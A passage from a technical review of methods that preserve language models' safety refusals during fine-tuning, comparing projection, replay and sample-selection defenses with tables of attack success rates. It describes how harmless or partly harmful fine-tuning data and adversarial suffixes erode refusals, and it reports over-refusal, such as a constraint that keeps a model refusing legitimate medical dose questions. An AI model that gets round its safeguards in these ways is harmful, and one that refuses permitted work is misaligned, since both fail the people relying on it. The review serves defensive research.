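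The second half of this argument is right, but it applies equally to a null-space constraint, which also comes from a fixed set of prompts. Whether the first half is right depends on how many matrices the constraint covers. A layer's input can change only if something earlier in the model has changed, so if every trained matrix satisfies ΔWX = 0 exactly, Δh is zero on the protected prompts, as the induction shows. Peng and colleagues fully fine-tune the model but project only the last feed-forward matrix in each layer. The attention matrices and the other feed-forward matrices can still shift the activations, so their method does need a second constraint, though weight constraints in general don't.

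Their second constraint uses a sparse autoencoder, trained mostly on harmful prompts that the model refused. It penalizes changes in 100 features that are active on such prompts:

L = L_task + λ × (average squared change in the features)

They tested each constraint alone and both together. The table gives the average share of harmful answers after training on three tasks (sentiment, news topics and mathematics):

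| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Weights only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 14.5% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2% | 17.1% | 19.7% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8% | 19.2% | 31.9% | 23.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7% | 17.0% | 20.0% | 10.1% |

The weight constraint accounts for most of the improvement. Adding the activation penalty helped clearly in two models, slightly in Llama-2 and not at all in Mistral. (For Llama-2 with the weight constraint, the paper gives an average of 17.8%, but the three scores behind it average 14.5%.)

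The accuracy figures are harder to believe. The doubly constrained models were 1.5 to 2.7 points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning, although a constraint usually makes a task harder to learn. Ordinary fine-tuning also brought Llama-2-7B to about 70% on grade-school mathematics, whereas Kim and colleagues reached 41.2% by fully fine-tuning the same chat model. These results can't establish that the method doesn't reduce task accuracy.

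The protection was weaker than GuardSpace's when the fine-tuning data included harmful examples. When 5% of the sentiment data was harmful, 10.5% of Llama-2-7B's answers were harmful, compared with 72.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. When half the data was harmful, the rates were 30.8% and 82.0%. Raising the learning rate increased harmful answers from 35% to 68%. An exact constraint on every matrix would keep the protected prompts safe at any learning rate, so the increase suggests that much of the damage comes from matrices or prompts that the constraint doesn't cover.

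The optimizer may also let updates change protected outputs. The published algorithm projects the gradient, but the researchers train with AdamW, which rescales each weight's gradient separately before taking a step. Suppose the protected input is (0.8, −0.6) and the projected gradient for one row of the matrix is (0.6, 0.8). The two are orthogonal, since 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. AdamW's first step would rescale the gradient to roughly (1, 1), whose dot product with the protected input is 0.2, so the step would change the protected output. Projecting the finished step instead of the gradient would fix this. So would building the projector into the layer, as GuardSpace does.

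### Projecting gradients instead of inputs

SafeGrad doesn't fix a subspace in advance. At each training step, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, compute one gradient for the user's task and another for a safety loss, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original model's on safety examples. If the two gradients have a negative dot product, they remove the conflicting part of the task gradient:

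g′_task = g_task − (g_task · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) g_safe

Suppose g_task = (3, −1) and g_safe = (0, 2). Their dot product is −2, so a step that helps the task would hurt safety. The correction gives (3, −1) + 0.5 × (0, 2) = (3, 0), and a step along this gradient doesn't change the safety loss to first order. The method then adds the safety gradient, so the model trains on (3, 2).

SafeGrad's protection is much looser than a null-space constraint. It removes one direction per step and applies to the average loss over a batch, so the model could become less likely to refuse one prompt and more likely to refuse another. But SafeGrad recomputes the direction at every step, so it doesn't rely on a subspace measured before training.

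Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on sentiment data with various shares of harmful examples. Raising the harmful share from 5% to 25% increased harmful answers from 34.9% to 53.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, but they stayed between 3.3% and 4.4% with SafeGrad. Average accuracy on the task was 93.7% with SafeGrad and 94.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. Mixing 100 safety examples into the training data worked as well as SafeGrad at a 5% harmful share (3.1% harmful answers) but was much less effective at 25% (37.5%).

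It is unclear whether the projection explains SafeGrad's results. The average cosine between the two gradients was −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was, so the projection would remove only about 0.25% of the gradient's squared length in the first case and less than 3% in the second. The gradients may conflict much more in some batches. But SafeGrad also trains on the safety loss at every step, and that loss teaches the model to match the original model's full probabilities instead of just to refuse. The comparison with mixed-in safety examples changes both the projection and the loss, so it doesn't isolate the projection's effect.

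When all the data was harmless, the average cosine was 0.02, so SafeGrad had no overall conflict to remove. But harmless data can still weaken refusals, which means a lack of conflict at one moment doesn't make a whole training run safe.

The same algebra works in reverse. OGPSA, the method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* that protects general ability during safety training, removes the general-ability directions from every safety gradient:

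g′_safe = g_safe − UUᵀg_safe

where the columns of U are orthogonal unit directions spanning the gradients on small sets of general examples. Among all steps that leave the losses on those examples unchanged to first order, this one lowers the safety loss fastest.

The researchers safety-trained Qwen2.5-7B with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers. Ordinary training cut its score on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 3.3% to 1.6%. With OGPSA, the SimpleQA score was 3.4%, and resistance to jailbreaks on StrongReject rose to 72.6, compared with 63.6 under ordinary training. Those runs recomputed the subspace every five steps, and when the researchers computed it only once, the SimpleQA score fell to 1.5%, about the same as with ordinary training. This is direct evidence that a subspace measured at the start can become useless as the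 weights change.

OGPSA sometimes lowers safety in exchange. After two stages of safety training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 59.4% on safety prompts from WildChat without the projection and 45.8% with it. Computing the extra gradients also takes time. One supervised run took 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA and 1 hour 49 minutes without it, though a run that mixed in 10,000 general examples took over 4 hours.

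### Freezing coefficients in new coordinates

The new coordinates in which Kim and colleagues freeze weights are the eigenvectors of the same matrix, XXᵀ. Freezing one entry stops one row of the weight matrix from changing its response to one input direction uⱼ:

(row i of ΔW) · uⱼ = 0

A null-space method imposes this condition on every row for every direction the safety prompts use. Kim and colleagues impose it only on the 10% of entries they freeze, so different rows can protect different directions. Their method leaves more room for learning but loses the exact guarantee, even for the prompts used to define the coordinates.

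In the new coordinates, the frozen entries covered 53.0% of the energy in safety activations and 35.9% in mathematics activations, measured on examples that were not used to choose the entries. In the original coordinates, the figures were 32.1% and 28.7%. The change of coordinates makes the protection more selective, but a large share of what it protects is still used for mathematics.

The effect on behavior is less clear. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, full fine-tuning on mathematics gave an ASR of 20.8%. Freezing the most important entries lowered it to 9.2% in the original coordinates and 6.9% in the new ones, with accuracy of 40.4% and 39.0% respectively. Most of the reduction therefore came from choosing the right entries to freeze rather than from the new coordinates. The share of entries frozen also made little difference, with an ASR of 6.8% at 1% frozen, 5.1% at 50%, and no steady trend in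 between. The reported range starts at 1%, so there is no run in the new coordinates with nothing frozen to show whether freezing is necessary at all.

### The methods on a common setup

The same paper contains the most useful comparison of earlier methods, because it runs them on the same models and the same harmless data. The table shows the versions that use LoRA, including Kim and colleagues' own method, WSR-LoRA. The ASR is an average over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak, and it counts any answer that doesn't begin with a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack.

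| Model and task | | LoRA | SafeLoRA | SaLoRA | AsFT | WSR-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | ASR | 25.9% | 8.3% | 30.8% | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| | Accuracy | 36.2% | 31.1% | 38.7% | 19.7% | 33.5% |
| Llama-2-13B, GSM8K | ASR | 21.6% | 3.6% | 17.8% | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| | Accuracy | 48.6% | 42.3% | 38.4% | 28.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | ASR | 5.8% | 3.9% | 6.6% | 3.4% | 4.2% |
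| | Accuracy | 25.3% | 22.0% | 23.2% | 5.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | ASR | 3.1% | 3.2% | 4.4% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| | Accuracy | 71.2% | 73.7% | 70.7% | 71.6% | 73.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | ASR | 12.9% | 4.9% | 11.3% | 4.8% | 5.2% |
| | Accuracy | 70.7% | 69.3% | 68.2% | 36.6% | 70.8% |

SaLoRA was less safe than ordinary LoRA in three of these five models and only slightly safer in the other two. One possible reason is that it blocked just 32 output directions per matrix in this setup and left thousands free. SafeLoRA did much better, despite its weaker theoretical basis.

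AsFT had the lowest ASR in four models, but it seems to have done so by preventing learning. Its accuracy in Llama-2-7B was 19.7%, below the 22.7% that Djuhera and colleagues measured for the same model before any fine-tuning. In the GuardSpace tests, AsFT used the same penalty strength and was more accurate than LoRA, at 26.0% against 23.8%. Those tests used a lower learning rate, trained fewer matrices and produced far smaller gains in accuracy, so the penalty probably has to be tuned for each setup.

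WSR-LoRA was about as safe as SafeLoRA and 1.5 to 2.5 points more accurate in four of the five models, a modest advantage. Kim and colleagues left important gaps by not testing GuardSpace or SafeGrad and not mixing in harmful data. Direct harmful requests succeeded at most 0.2% of the time with every method in the table, so the safety comparison is almost entirely about jailbreaks.

### Over-refusal and unwanted refusals

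The tests of GuardSpace and of the coupled constraints don't measure refusals of harmless prompts. Peng and colleagues do report scores on AlpacaEval, which compares the quality of answers to ordinary instructions. Their method scored within about two points of ordinary fine-tuning. That rules out blanket refusal, but AlpacaEval could easily miss extra caution on prompts that merely sound dangerous.

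*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* reports that Llama-3.1-8B scored 81.0% on XSTest after ordinary preference training and 95.0% with OGPSA. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and 200 unsafe ones. Nearly all the paper's XSTest scores are multiples of 0.5, which fits the 200 unsafe prompts but not the 250 safe ones. The scores therefore probably measure how often the model refused unsafe requests, not over-refusal.

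In principle, a null-space constraint shouldn't add refusals, because it keeps the original model's behavior on the protected prompts. But it also preserves any harmful answers the original model gave to those prompts. Peng and colleagues avoid this by using only prompts that the model correctly refused. It is harder to avoid preserving unwanted refusals. A hospital might fine-tune a model to answer questions about lethal drug doses, which the original refuses. Those questions produce activations close to those of requests for poisons, so a constraint that protects the refusal of poison requests will make the refusal of dose questions difficult to remove.

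## Does protection last through several rounds of fine-tuning?

Protection can last through several rounds, but it weakens with each one. A company might fine-tune the same model on medical questions, then contracts, then code, and small losses of safety can add up. SafeAnchor, which protects a safety subspace and updates it after every round, slowed the loss to about two points per round on a 100-point scale. Changing the training data can also preserve refusals, sometimes without identifying a subspace.

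### Methods from continual learning

Researchers in continual learning train one model on several tasks in turn. Their central problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model abruptly loses an old skill while learning a new one. Four of their methods also appear repeatedly in research on refusals.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), makes it expensive to change weights that mattered for the old task:

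L = L_new + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

Here θᵢ is one weight and Fᵢ is its entry on the diagonal of the old task's Fisher information matrix. Because EWC uses only the diagonal, it penalizes each weight's change separately. It therefore also penalizes harmless combinations of changes, such as raising weight a and lowering weight b by the same amount when the old skill depends only on a + b.

Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) constrains the direction of each step. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, store the gradients of the model's scores for the correct answers on old examples. They turn these into orthogonal unit vectors v₁, v₂, … and subtract the matching parts of each new gradient g:

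g′ = g − (v₁ · g)v₁ − (v₂ · g)v₂ − …

A small step along g′ leaves the old scores almost unchanged, but a large one may not. The number of stored gradients also grows with every task.

Gradient projection memory stores directions in a layer's inputs instead. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) starts from the fact that a layer's gradient is a sum of terms δxᵀ, where x is an input and δ is the error at the output. Every row of the gradient therefore lies in the span of the inputs. If the columns of M are orthogonal unit vectors spanning the old inputs, the method replaces a new gradient G with

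G′ = G − GMMᵀ

This is the same null-space constraint that GuardSpace uses, with inputs from old tasks in place of harmful prompts.

O-LoRA, the method in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (2023), freezes the LoRA adapter from each finished task and trains a new one in an orthogonal subspace. *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) gives the constraint as BᵢᵀBₜ = 0 for every earlier adapter i, which training enforces approximately by penalizing ‖BᵢᵀBₜ‖². Under this constraint, the new adapter's output lies in directions that the old ones don't use.

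These methods were designed to preserve accuracy on earlier tasks. For example, Farajtabar and colleagues trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits in five versions, one after another, each with the pixels shuffled differently. After the fifth, its accuracy on the first version was 79.5% with OGD, 64.5% with EWC and 60.6% with no protection.

Refusal is harder to protect. A digit task has a fixed kind of input, but a model has to refuse requests that nobody has written yet, including new jailbreaks. The new data may also contain harmful answers, which teach the model to comply instead of refusing. O-LoRA also has no earlier adapter that represents refusal, because the model learned to refuse before the first adapter existed. *RefusalGuard* argues that catastrophic forgetting alone doesn't adequately explain the loss of refusals, citing the damage to refusal directions as evidence.

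### How SafeAnchor works

Guo, Wu and Yiu designed SafeAnchor for repeated fine-tuning. It has five steps:

1. Before the first round, use safety examples to find the Fisher safety subspace of the LoRA weights, and store its directions (about eight per layer) as the columns of V.
2. During training, replace each task gradient g with g − (1 − α)VVᵀg. The fraction α is zero in layers where the safety answers are very sensitive to the weights, and larger elsewhere.
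3. Add a small penalty for moving the model's probabilities on the safety examples away from what they were at the start of the round.
4. After the round, test the model on 200 harmful prompts. If its refusal rate is more than 5% below the original level, train for 200 more steps on a mixture of safety examples and task data.
5. Recompute the eigenvectors, merge them with the old ones, and keep the directions that account for 90% of the combined total.

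They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 5,000 examples each from medicine, law and code, and later added finance and science. The table gives a composite safety score after each round, averaged over five runs:

| | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| LoRA with 10% safety data | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
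| SafeGrad | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor also kept about 95% of the improvement on the first three domains. Results were similar for Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose safety score after three rounds was 82.6 with SafeAnchor and 39.2 with plain LoRA. The order of the three domains hardly affected Llama's final safety score, which across all six orders was between 83.9 and 85.2 with SafeAnchor and between 40.5 and 44.9 with plain LoRA. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also found that, without protection, safety fell in all six orders of three other tasks.

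SafeAnchor slows the decline but doesn't stop it. At 2 points per round, its score would take about 12 rounds to fall to 67.4, the level SafeGrad reaches after three. One reason may be that the penalty in step 3 compares the model with its state at the start of the round instead of with the original model, so it doesn't reverse earlier losses.

### What the safety score measures

The composite is the average of three numbers: the refusal rate on harmful prompts, a truthfulness score, and 100 minus a bias score. It can therefore fall a long way for reasons unrelated to refusal. The three parts add up to 3 × 91.4 = 274.2 at the start and 74.7 after five rounds of plain LoRA. Refusals can explain at most 100 points of that 199.5-point fall, so about half of the loss, or more, came from truthfulness and bias. SafeAnchor's composite fell from 91.4 to 85.2, and its refusal rate could have dropped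 by as much as 18.6 percentage points or not at all.

The method is supposed to monitor refusals alone, but the appendix applies the 5% tolerance in step 4 to the composite score of 91.4.

A more direct test supports SafeAnchor. After three rounds of fine-tuning, Guo, Wu and Yiu added meaningless suffixes to harmful requests, optimizing each suffix to elicit a harmful answer. The SafeAnchor model still refused 78.4% of them, compared with 54.6% for SafeGrad and 31.2% for plain LoRA. The researchers used only 20 optimization steps instead of the usual 500, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often. None of their tests measures over-refusal, which the extra safety training could increase.

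### What each part contributes

The researchers added the parts one at a time and measured the results after three rounds:

| | Safety | Domain performance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Strict projection (α = 0) | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Relaxed projection | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| Relaxed projection and penalty | 83.7 | 61.1 |
| Full SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |
| Full SafeAnchor, subspace never updated | 80.1 | 61.0 |

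Projection accounts for most of the gain. Relaxing the projection improved both safety and domain performance, even though it lets more of the task gradient into the safety subspace. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that any movement inside the subspace erodes safety. Strict projection may force larger changes outside the subspace, or some of the protected directions may matter little for safety.

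Updating the subspace improved results by 5.1 points, even though the subspace seemed to change slowly, with an average cosine of 0.87 to 0.91 between consecutive rounds. If every direction had rotated by about 35 degrees, which corresponds to the overall average cosine of 0.82, a projector built from the original subspace would miss about a third (1 − 0.82²) of the energy of a gradient lying in the current one. A subspace that seems stable can therefore be too outdated to give full protection.

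Merging may also hide some of the rotation. Suppose the old direction is (1, 0) and the new one is (0.8, 0.6), 37 degrees away. The direction midway between them, (0.95, 0.32), accounts for exactly 90% of the combined total, so the method would keep only that direction. The stored direction would have rotated by only 18 degrees.

SafeAnchor finds its directions from gradients of the log-probabilities of recorded answers, which may be another weakness. Farajtabar and colleagues avoid these gradients because they are close to zero for examples the model already handles well. A refusal that the model gives with near certainty would barely affect SafeAnchor's Fisher matrix, while an answer in an unfamiliar style could dominate it.

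### Could the protected directions use up the space?

Guo, Wu and Yiu warn that many rounds of fine-tuning could leave no unprotected directions for learning, although they saw no sign of this after five rounds. By a simple count, the risk is small. A rank-16 adapter on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 131,072 weights. If each domain added eight protected directions, 100 domains would take up 800, or 0.6% of the total. SafeAnchor uses even fewer, because merging kept the protected subspace at about eight directions throughout.

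Overlap between the protected directions and useful gradients is a more serious limit. Completely blocking eight directions lowered domain performance from 62.7 to 58.3, a loss of 18% of the improvement from training. Those directions would contain only 0.006% of a random gradient's energy, so task gradients presumably concentrate in some of them. Protecting more directions, by raising the share of the Fisher total that the subspace had to cover from 80% to 95%, increased safety from 82.8 to 85.9 but lowered domain performance from 62.0 to 59.8. If later domains need the directions that earlier ones added, learning could suffer long before the space is full.

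The count also assumes that each direction in the adapter's coordinates corresponds to the same change in the model in every round. SafeAnchor's published algorithm initializes a new adapter for each domain. A change in B alters the model's weights by that change multiplied by A, so if A starts from new random numbers, a protected direction from the old adapter corresponds to a different change in the model. The high cosines between rounds suggest that this didn't happen, perhaps because A started with the same values each time.

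Some other methods have less space. O-LoRA reserves 16 output directions for each rank-16 adapter, so a matrix with 4,096 outputs has room for only 256 adapters. Gradient projection memory reserves input directions, and a single varied task could use many of the 4,096 available.

### Replaying safety examples

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat safety training as the first task and a customer's data as the second. They trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on grade-school mathematics, with and without harmful examples in the data:

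| | ASR, harmless data | ASR, 10% harmful data | Accuracy, harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 24.8% |
| EWC | 44.8% | not tested | 23.8% |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 2.7% | 20.4% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 16.6% | 22.6% |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5% | 2.3% | 22.0% |

The last two methods use 250 stored safety examples. A-GEM removes the part of the task gradient that conflicts with the gradient on those examples, by the same formula as SafeGrad. Dark experience replay also stores the original model's logits z, the scores it turns into probabilities, and trains the new model to reproduce them:

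L = L_task + λ × (average of ‖f(x) − z‖²)

where f(x) is the new model's logits on a stored example. Learning without forgetting needs no safety examples, because it penalizes changes in the final activations on the customer's own data. Its ASR with 10% harmful data is identical to its ASR with harmless data on all three tasks the researchers tried, which may be a copying error. With 20% harmful data, it rose to 55.6%.

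Much of the benefit of dark experience replay probably comes from the safety examples themselves. With 10% harmful data, mixing safety examples into ordinary training lowered the ASR to 5.8%, not far above the 2.3% reached by dark experience replay, which also uses stored logits. After dark experience replay, the model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

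These tests cover only one round of fine-tuning. Mixing in safety data was much less effective in the SafeAnchor tests, even after one round. The two results may not conflict, because training on examples of refusals doesn't make a model more truthful or less biased, and truthfulness and bias make up two thirds of the SafeAnchor score.

### Leaving out examples with large gradients

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, use no safety examples. In each batch, they discard training examples with unusually high or low loss, measure how large a gradient each remaining one produces, and train on those closest to the median, equal to a fifth of the batch. They fine-tuned three models on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn. The table gives the average ASR over the four stages:

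| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Selection by gradient | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, average task accuracy was about the same in Llama and higher in the Qwen models, though training took 1.5 times as long. Capping the length of large gradients lowered Qwen2.5's ASR only to 31.2%, so smaller steps alone don't explain the benefit.

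The examples with the largest gradients had very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for those near the median. Bach and colleagues think the gradients are large because terse answers clash with the model's usual style. If so, selecting examples by answer length might work just as well. Some of the improvement could also be a judging error. Models trained on terse answers may give more single-letter answers, which the judge, Llama Guard, often marks as unsafe.

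Task order mattered much more here than in the SafeAnchor tests. When medical questions came before mathematics, Llama's ASR was 7.8% with random selection and 1.0% with selection by gradient. O-LoRA also did far better here than in the SafeAnchor tests, where it raised the final safety score only from 43.6 to 48.7. The two sets of tests used different models, tasks and safety measures, so it is unclear which results are more typical.

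### Teaching refusals that are easier to retain

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) change the safety training that comes before fine-tuning. They argue that models easily lose refusals because refusals are stock phrases, very different from what the model would otherwise write. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful prompts began with "I cannot provide information", whereas the most common opening for ordinary prompts began about 1% of answers. In another experiment, a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence, which suggests it was mostly memorizing a string.

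Their alternative is to train on explanations of why each particular request is harmful. They trained three base models on 9,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 harmful ones, then on 10,000 harmless examples from Alpaca:

| | Safety answers in training | Harmful answers before Alpaca | Harmful answers after Alpaca | Safe answers remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% | 50% |
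| | Explanations | 28.8% | 58.7% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% | 18% |
| | Explanations | 10.5% | 70.1% | 33% |
| Llama-3-8B | Fixed refusals | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35% |
| | Explanations | 35.1% | 60.6% | 61% |

The last column shows the share of safe answers after fine-tuning on Alpaca divided by the share before it. Explanations lasted better in all three models, but each model still ended up giving harmful answers to most harmful requests.

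The evidence that unusual wording causes the forgetting is weaker. Zhang and colleagues measured unusualness by the perplexity of the safety answers under the original model. This correlated with the later rise in harmfulness at 0.49 to 0.67 within each model, but only 0.28 when they pooled the results. The explanations were also longer and more varied than the fixed refusals, and either difference could have helped. The advantage was much smaller with preference training. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, 45.8% of the answers from Vicuna-7B, another chat model, were harmful with their method, compared with 48.5% with standard preference data.

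## Why can an update that starts outside the safety subspace drift into it?

An update can drift into the safety subspace because the direction of training changes as the weights change. Springer and colleagues prove that training can start at right angles to the most safety-sensitive directions and still curve towards them. Their proof describes training without a defense, so their conclusion that projection defenses offer only temporary protection doesn't follow from it.

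### Why a random update would do little harm

If safety depends on d directions in a space of n weights, a random update has on average d/n of its squared length in those directions. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 100 such directions, that is 100/16,777,216, or about 0.0006%.

The effect on safety is equally small. The loss of safety from a small update δ is roughly ½ δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher matrix for safety examples. For a random update of length η, this averages

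η² × (sum of F's eigenvalues) / 2n

If each of the 100 directions has an eigenvalue of 100 and all the others have zero, a random update of length 1 raises the loss by about 0.0003, while an update of the same length inside the sensitive subspace raises it by 50.

If fine-tuning worked like this, training on harmless data would almost never weaken refusals. It often does, so Springer and colleagues reject the calculation's assumptions that updates are random and that F stays the same throughout training.

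### Why real updates are not random

Experiments on small networks give good evidence against the first assumption. In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on one task and then another. Nearly 10% of the squared length of the second task's update lay in the 0.06% of directions where the first task's loss was most sharply curved, over 150 times the share expected by chance. The overlap appeared even when the first task was classifying images and the second was judging the sentiment of text.

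One explanation is that the overlap comes from the weights the two tasks share. Training tends to leave weight matrices with low effective rank. If a layer passes on only 10 of 1,000 directions, the new task's gradients and the old task's sensitive directions both have to fit into those 10, however different the data are. The proof covers only simplified networks without nonlinearities, and none of the experiments involve refusals, but the explanation may still apply to language models because they also use the same weights across tasks.

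Gradients also tend to align with the directions in which their own task's loss curves most, which *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* analyzes in a simplified setting. But those directions aren't necessarily the ones that matter for safety.

The small-network results also raise a problem for Springer and colleagues, whose theory concerns updates that start almost orthogonal to the sensitive directions. The updates in the small networks overlapped with those directions from the first steps. If language models behave the same way, refusals could weaken immediately, even without the path curving.

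An experiment by Guo and colleagues suggests that the update's initial direction explains only part of the damage. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of openly harmful data, then fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 least similar. The attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. With a second ranking method, it rose to 66.7%. Selecting examples by their initial gradients therefore helped, but most of the damage remained. This is consistent with the update drifting into the safety subspace later in training, although a gradient can differ from those of harmful data and still overlap with that subspace.

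### How the path curves

Springer and colleagues study gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps. The time t corresponds roughly to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Early in training, the weights θ follow

θ(t) − θ₀ = −tg + (t²/2)Hg + terms of order t³

Here g is the gradient of the task loss at the start, and H is the loss's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The first term is the update's initial direction, and the second is how its path bends. Even if g has no component in the safety subspace, Hg may have one.

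Let P project onto the d most sensitive directions. The alignment instability condition has three parts:

1. **Sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions.** The top d eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the rest add up to at most a small number ε.
2. **Training starts almost orthogonal to them.** The length of Pg is at most ε.
3. **The path bends towards them.** The length of F^½PHg is at least γ. The factor F^½ multiplies each direction by the square root of its eigenvalue, so bends towards more sensitive directions count for more.

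If the initial overlap is negligible, the sensitivity-weighted movement into the subspace is at least about γt²/2. Safety loss is half the square of that movement, so it grows at least as fast as γ²t⁴/8 (the fourth-power law) early in training.

A model with two weights, x and y, shows how it works. Let the task loss be L = −x + cxy and the safety loss be λy²/2, so only y matters for safety. At the origin, the gradient is (−1, 0), and training starts by increasing x alone. But the slope of L along y is cx, which grows as x grows, and this pushes y downwards. Early on, x ≈ t and y ≈ −ct²/2, so the safety loss is about λc²t⁴/8. With c = 0.1 and λ = 100:

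| t | y | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.0125 | 0.008 |
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.125 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 2.0 |

Doubling the training time multiplies the safety loss by 16. A model could therefore look stable for a while and then deteriorate quickly, which is how Springer and colleagues explain reports of sudden safety failures.

However, a fourth power grows slowly at first, so even a slight initial overlap can matter more early on. Suppose the starting direction is (1, −0.05) instead of (1, 0), which puts 0.25% of its squared length along y. That overlap alone moves y by −0.05t and lowers safety by 0.125t². Until t = 1, this is more than the bend lowers it. Springer and colleagues cite a case in which refusals dropped sharply within five training steps, and direct overlap could explain that at least as well as curvature.

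### Does this defeat projection defenses?

Springer and colleagues call the kind of projection GuardSpace uses "a snapshot solution" and argue that curvature will eventually bend training back into the sensitive directions unless the projection is updated as those directions change. The two-weight example doesn't support this. If a defense removes the y-component of every step, y stays at zero, however strongly the task loss pushes on it.

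The same is true with any number of weights. Ordinary gradient flow moves along −g, but projected training moves along −(I − P)g, so every step stays outside the safety subspace and, if that subspace is fixed, the path never enters it. The theorem applies to weaker precautions, such as projecting only the first step or approving a dataset because its first gradient looks safe, but not to projecting every step. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* builds GuardSpace's projector into the layer, and *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* also describes projecting every update during training.

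Curvature also can't break an exact null-space constraint that applies to every trained matrix. It could still matter for prompts the constraint doesn't protect, or when a method treats small eigenvalues as zero.

A fixed projection can fail if the sensitive directions rotate. Change the safety loss in the example to

λ(y − ax²)²/2

The safe weights now lie on the curve y = ax² instead of the straight line y = 0. At the origin, y is still the only sensitive direction, but the direction tilts as x grows. With the same c and λ, the safety losses at t = 1 are approximately:

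| Shape of the safe region | No defense | y held at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Straight (a = 0) | 0.125 | 0 |
| Curves away from the training path (a = 0.05) | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Curves along with the training path (a = −0.05) | 0 | 0.125 |

When the safe region curves, the projected model's safety loss again grows as a fourth power, 0.125t⁴. The Fisher matrix at the starting point can't predict this loss because it describes only second-order effects. In the last row, the defense is worse than doing nothing because it prevents the model from following the safe region.

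Rotation is therefore a reason to keep updating a protected subspace, as SafeAnchor does after each round. The strength of the sensitivity can also change. Guo and colleagues found that the largest safety eigenvalue in one of the final layer's matrices grew 11-fold after full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

A projection can also fail because it leaves some sensitive directions unprotected. Suppose x has an eigenvalue of 1, a hundredth of y's. Training moves straight along x, so the safety loss is t²/2, which is 0.5 at t = 1 and 2.0 at t = 2. Up to t = 2, this loss is at least as large as the bend towards y would have caused without any defense. Condition 1 rules out such cases by assuming that the remaining eigenvalues are negligible, but they may not be negligible for practical methods, since SafeAnchor's subspace covers only 90% of the Fisher total.

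### Is the proof consistent?

The main text says that rotation adds only constant-factor and lower-order corrections. The appendix gives the details. It assumes that F changes by at most K for each unit of movement in the weights, and uses a standard theorem, due to Davis and Kahan, to limit how far the subspace can rotate:

‖P(θ) − P(θ₀)‖ ≤ 2K‖θ − θ₀‖ / Λ

where Λ is the gap between the d-th eigenvalue of F and the next one. The rotation grows in proportion to t, and so does the distance the weights have moved. Their product is therefore of order t², the same as the bend itself. The guaranteed movement into the subspace becomes

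(γ/2 − ρ)t², minus the term for initial overlap and terms of order t³

The steps of the proof give ρ = 2√λ₁K‖g‖²/Λ, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue, so rotation can cancel the whole effect. The appendix requires γ > ρ, but its formula is positive only if γ > 2ρ.

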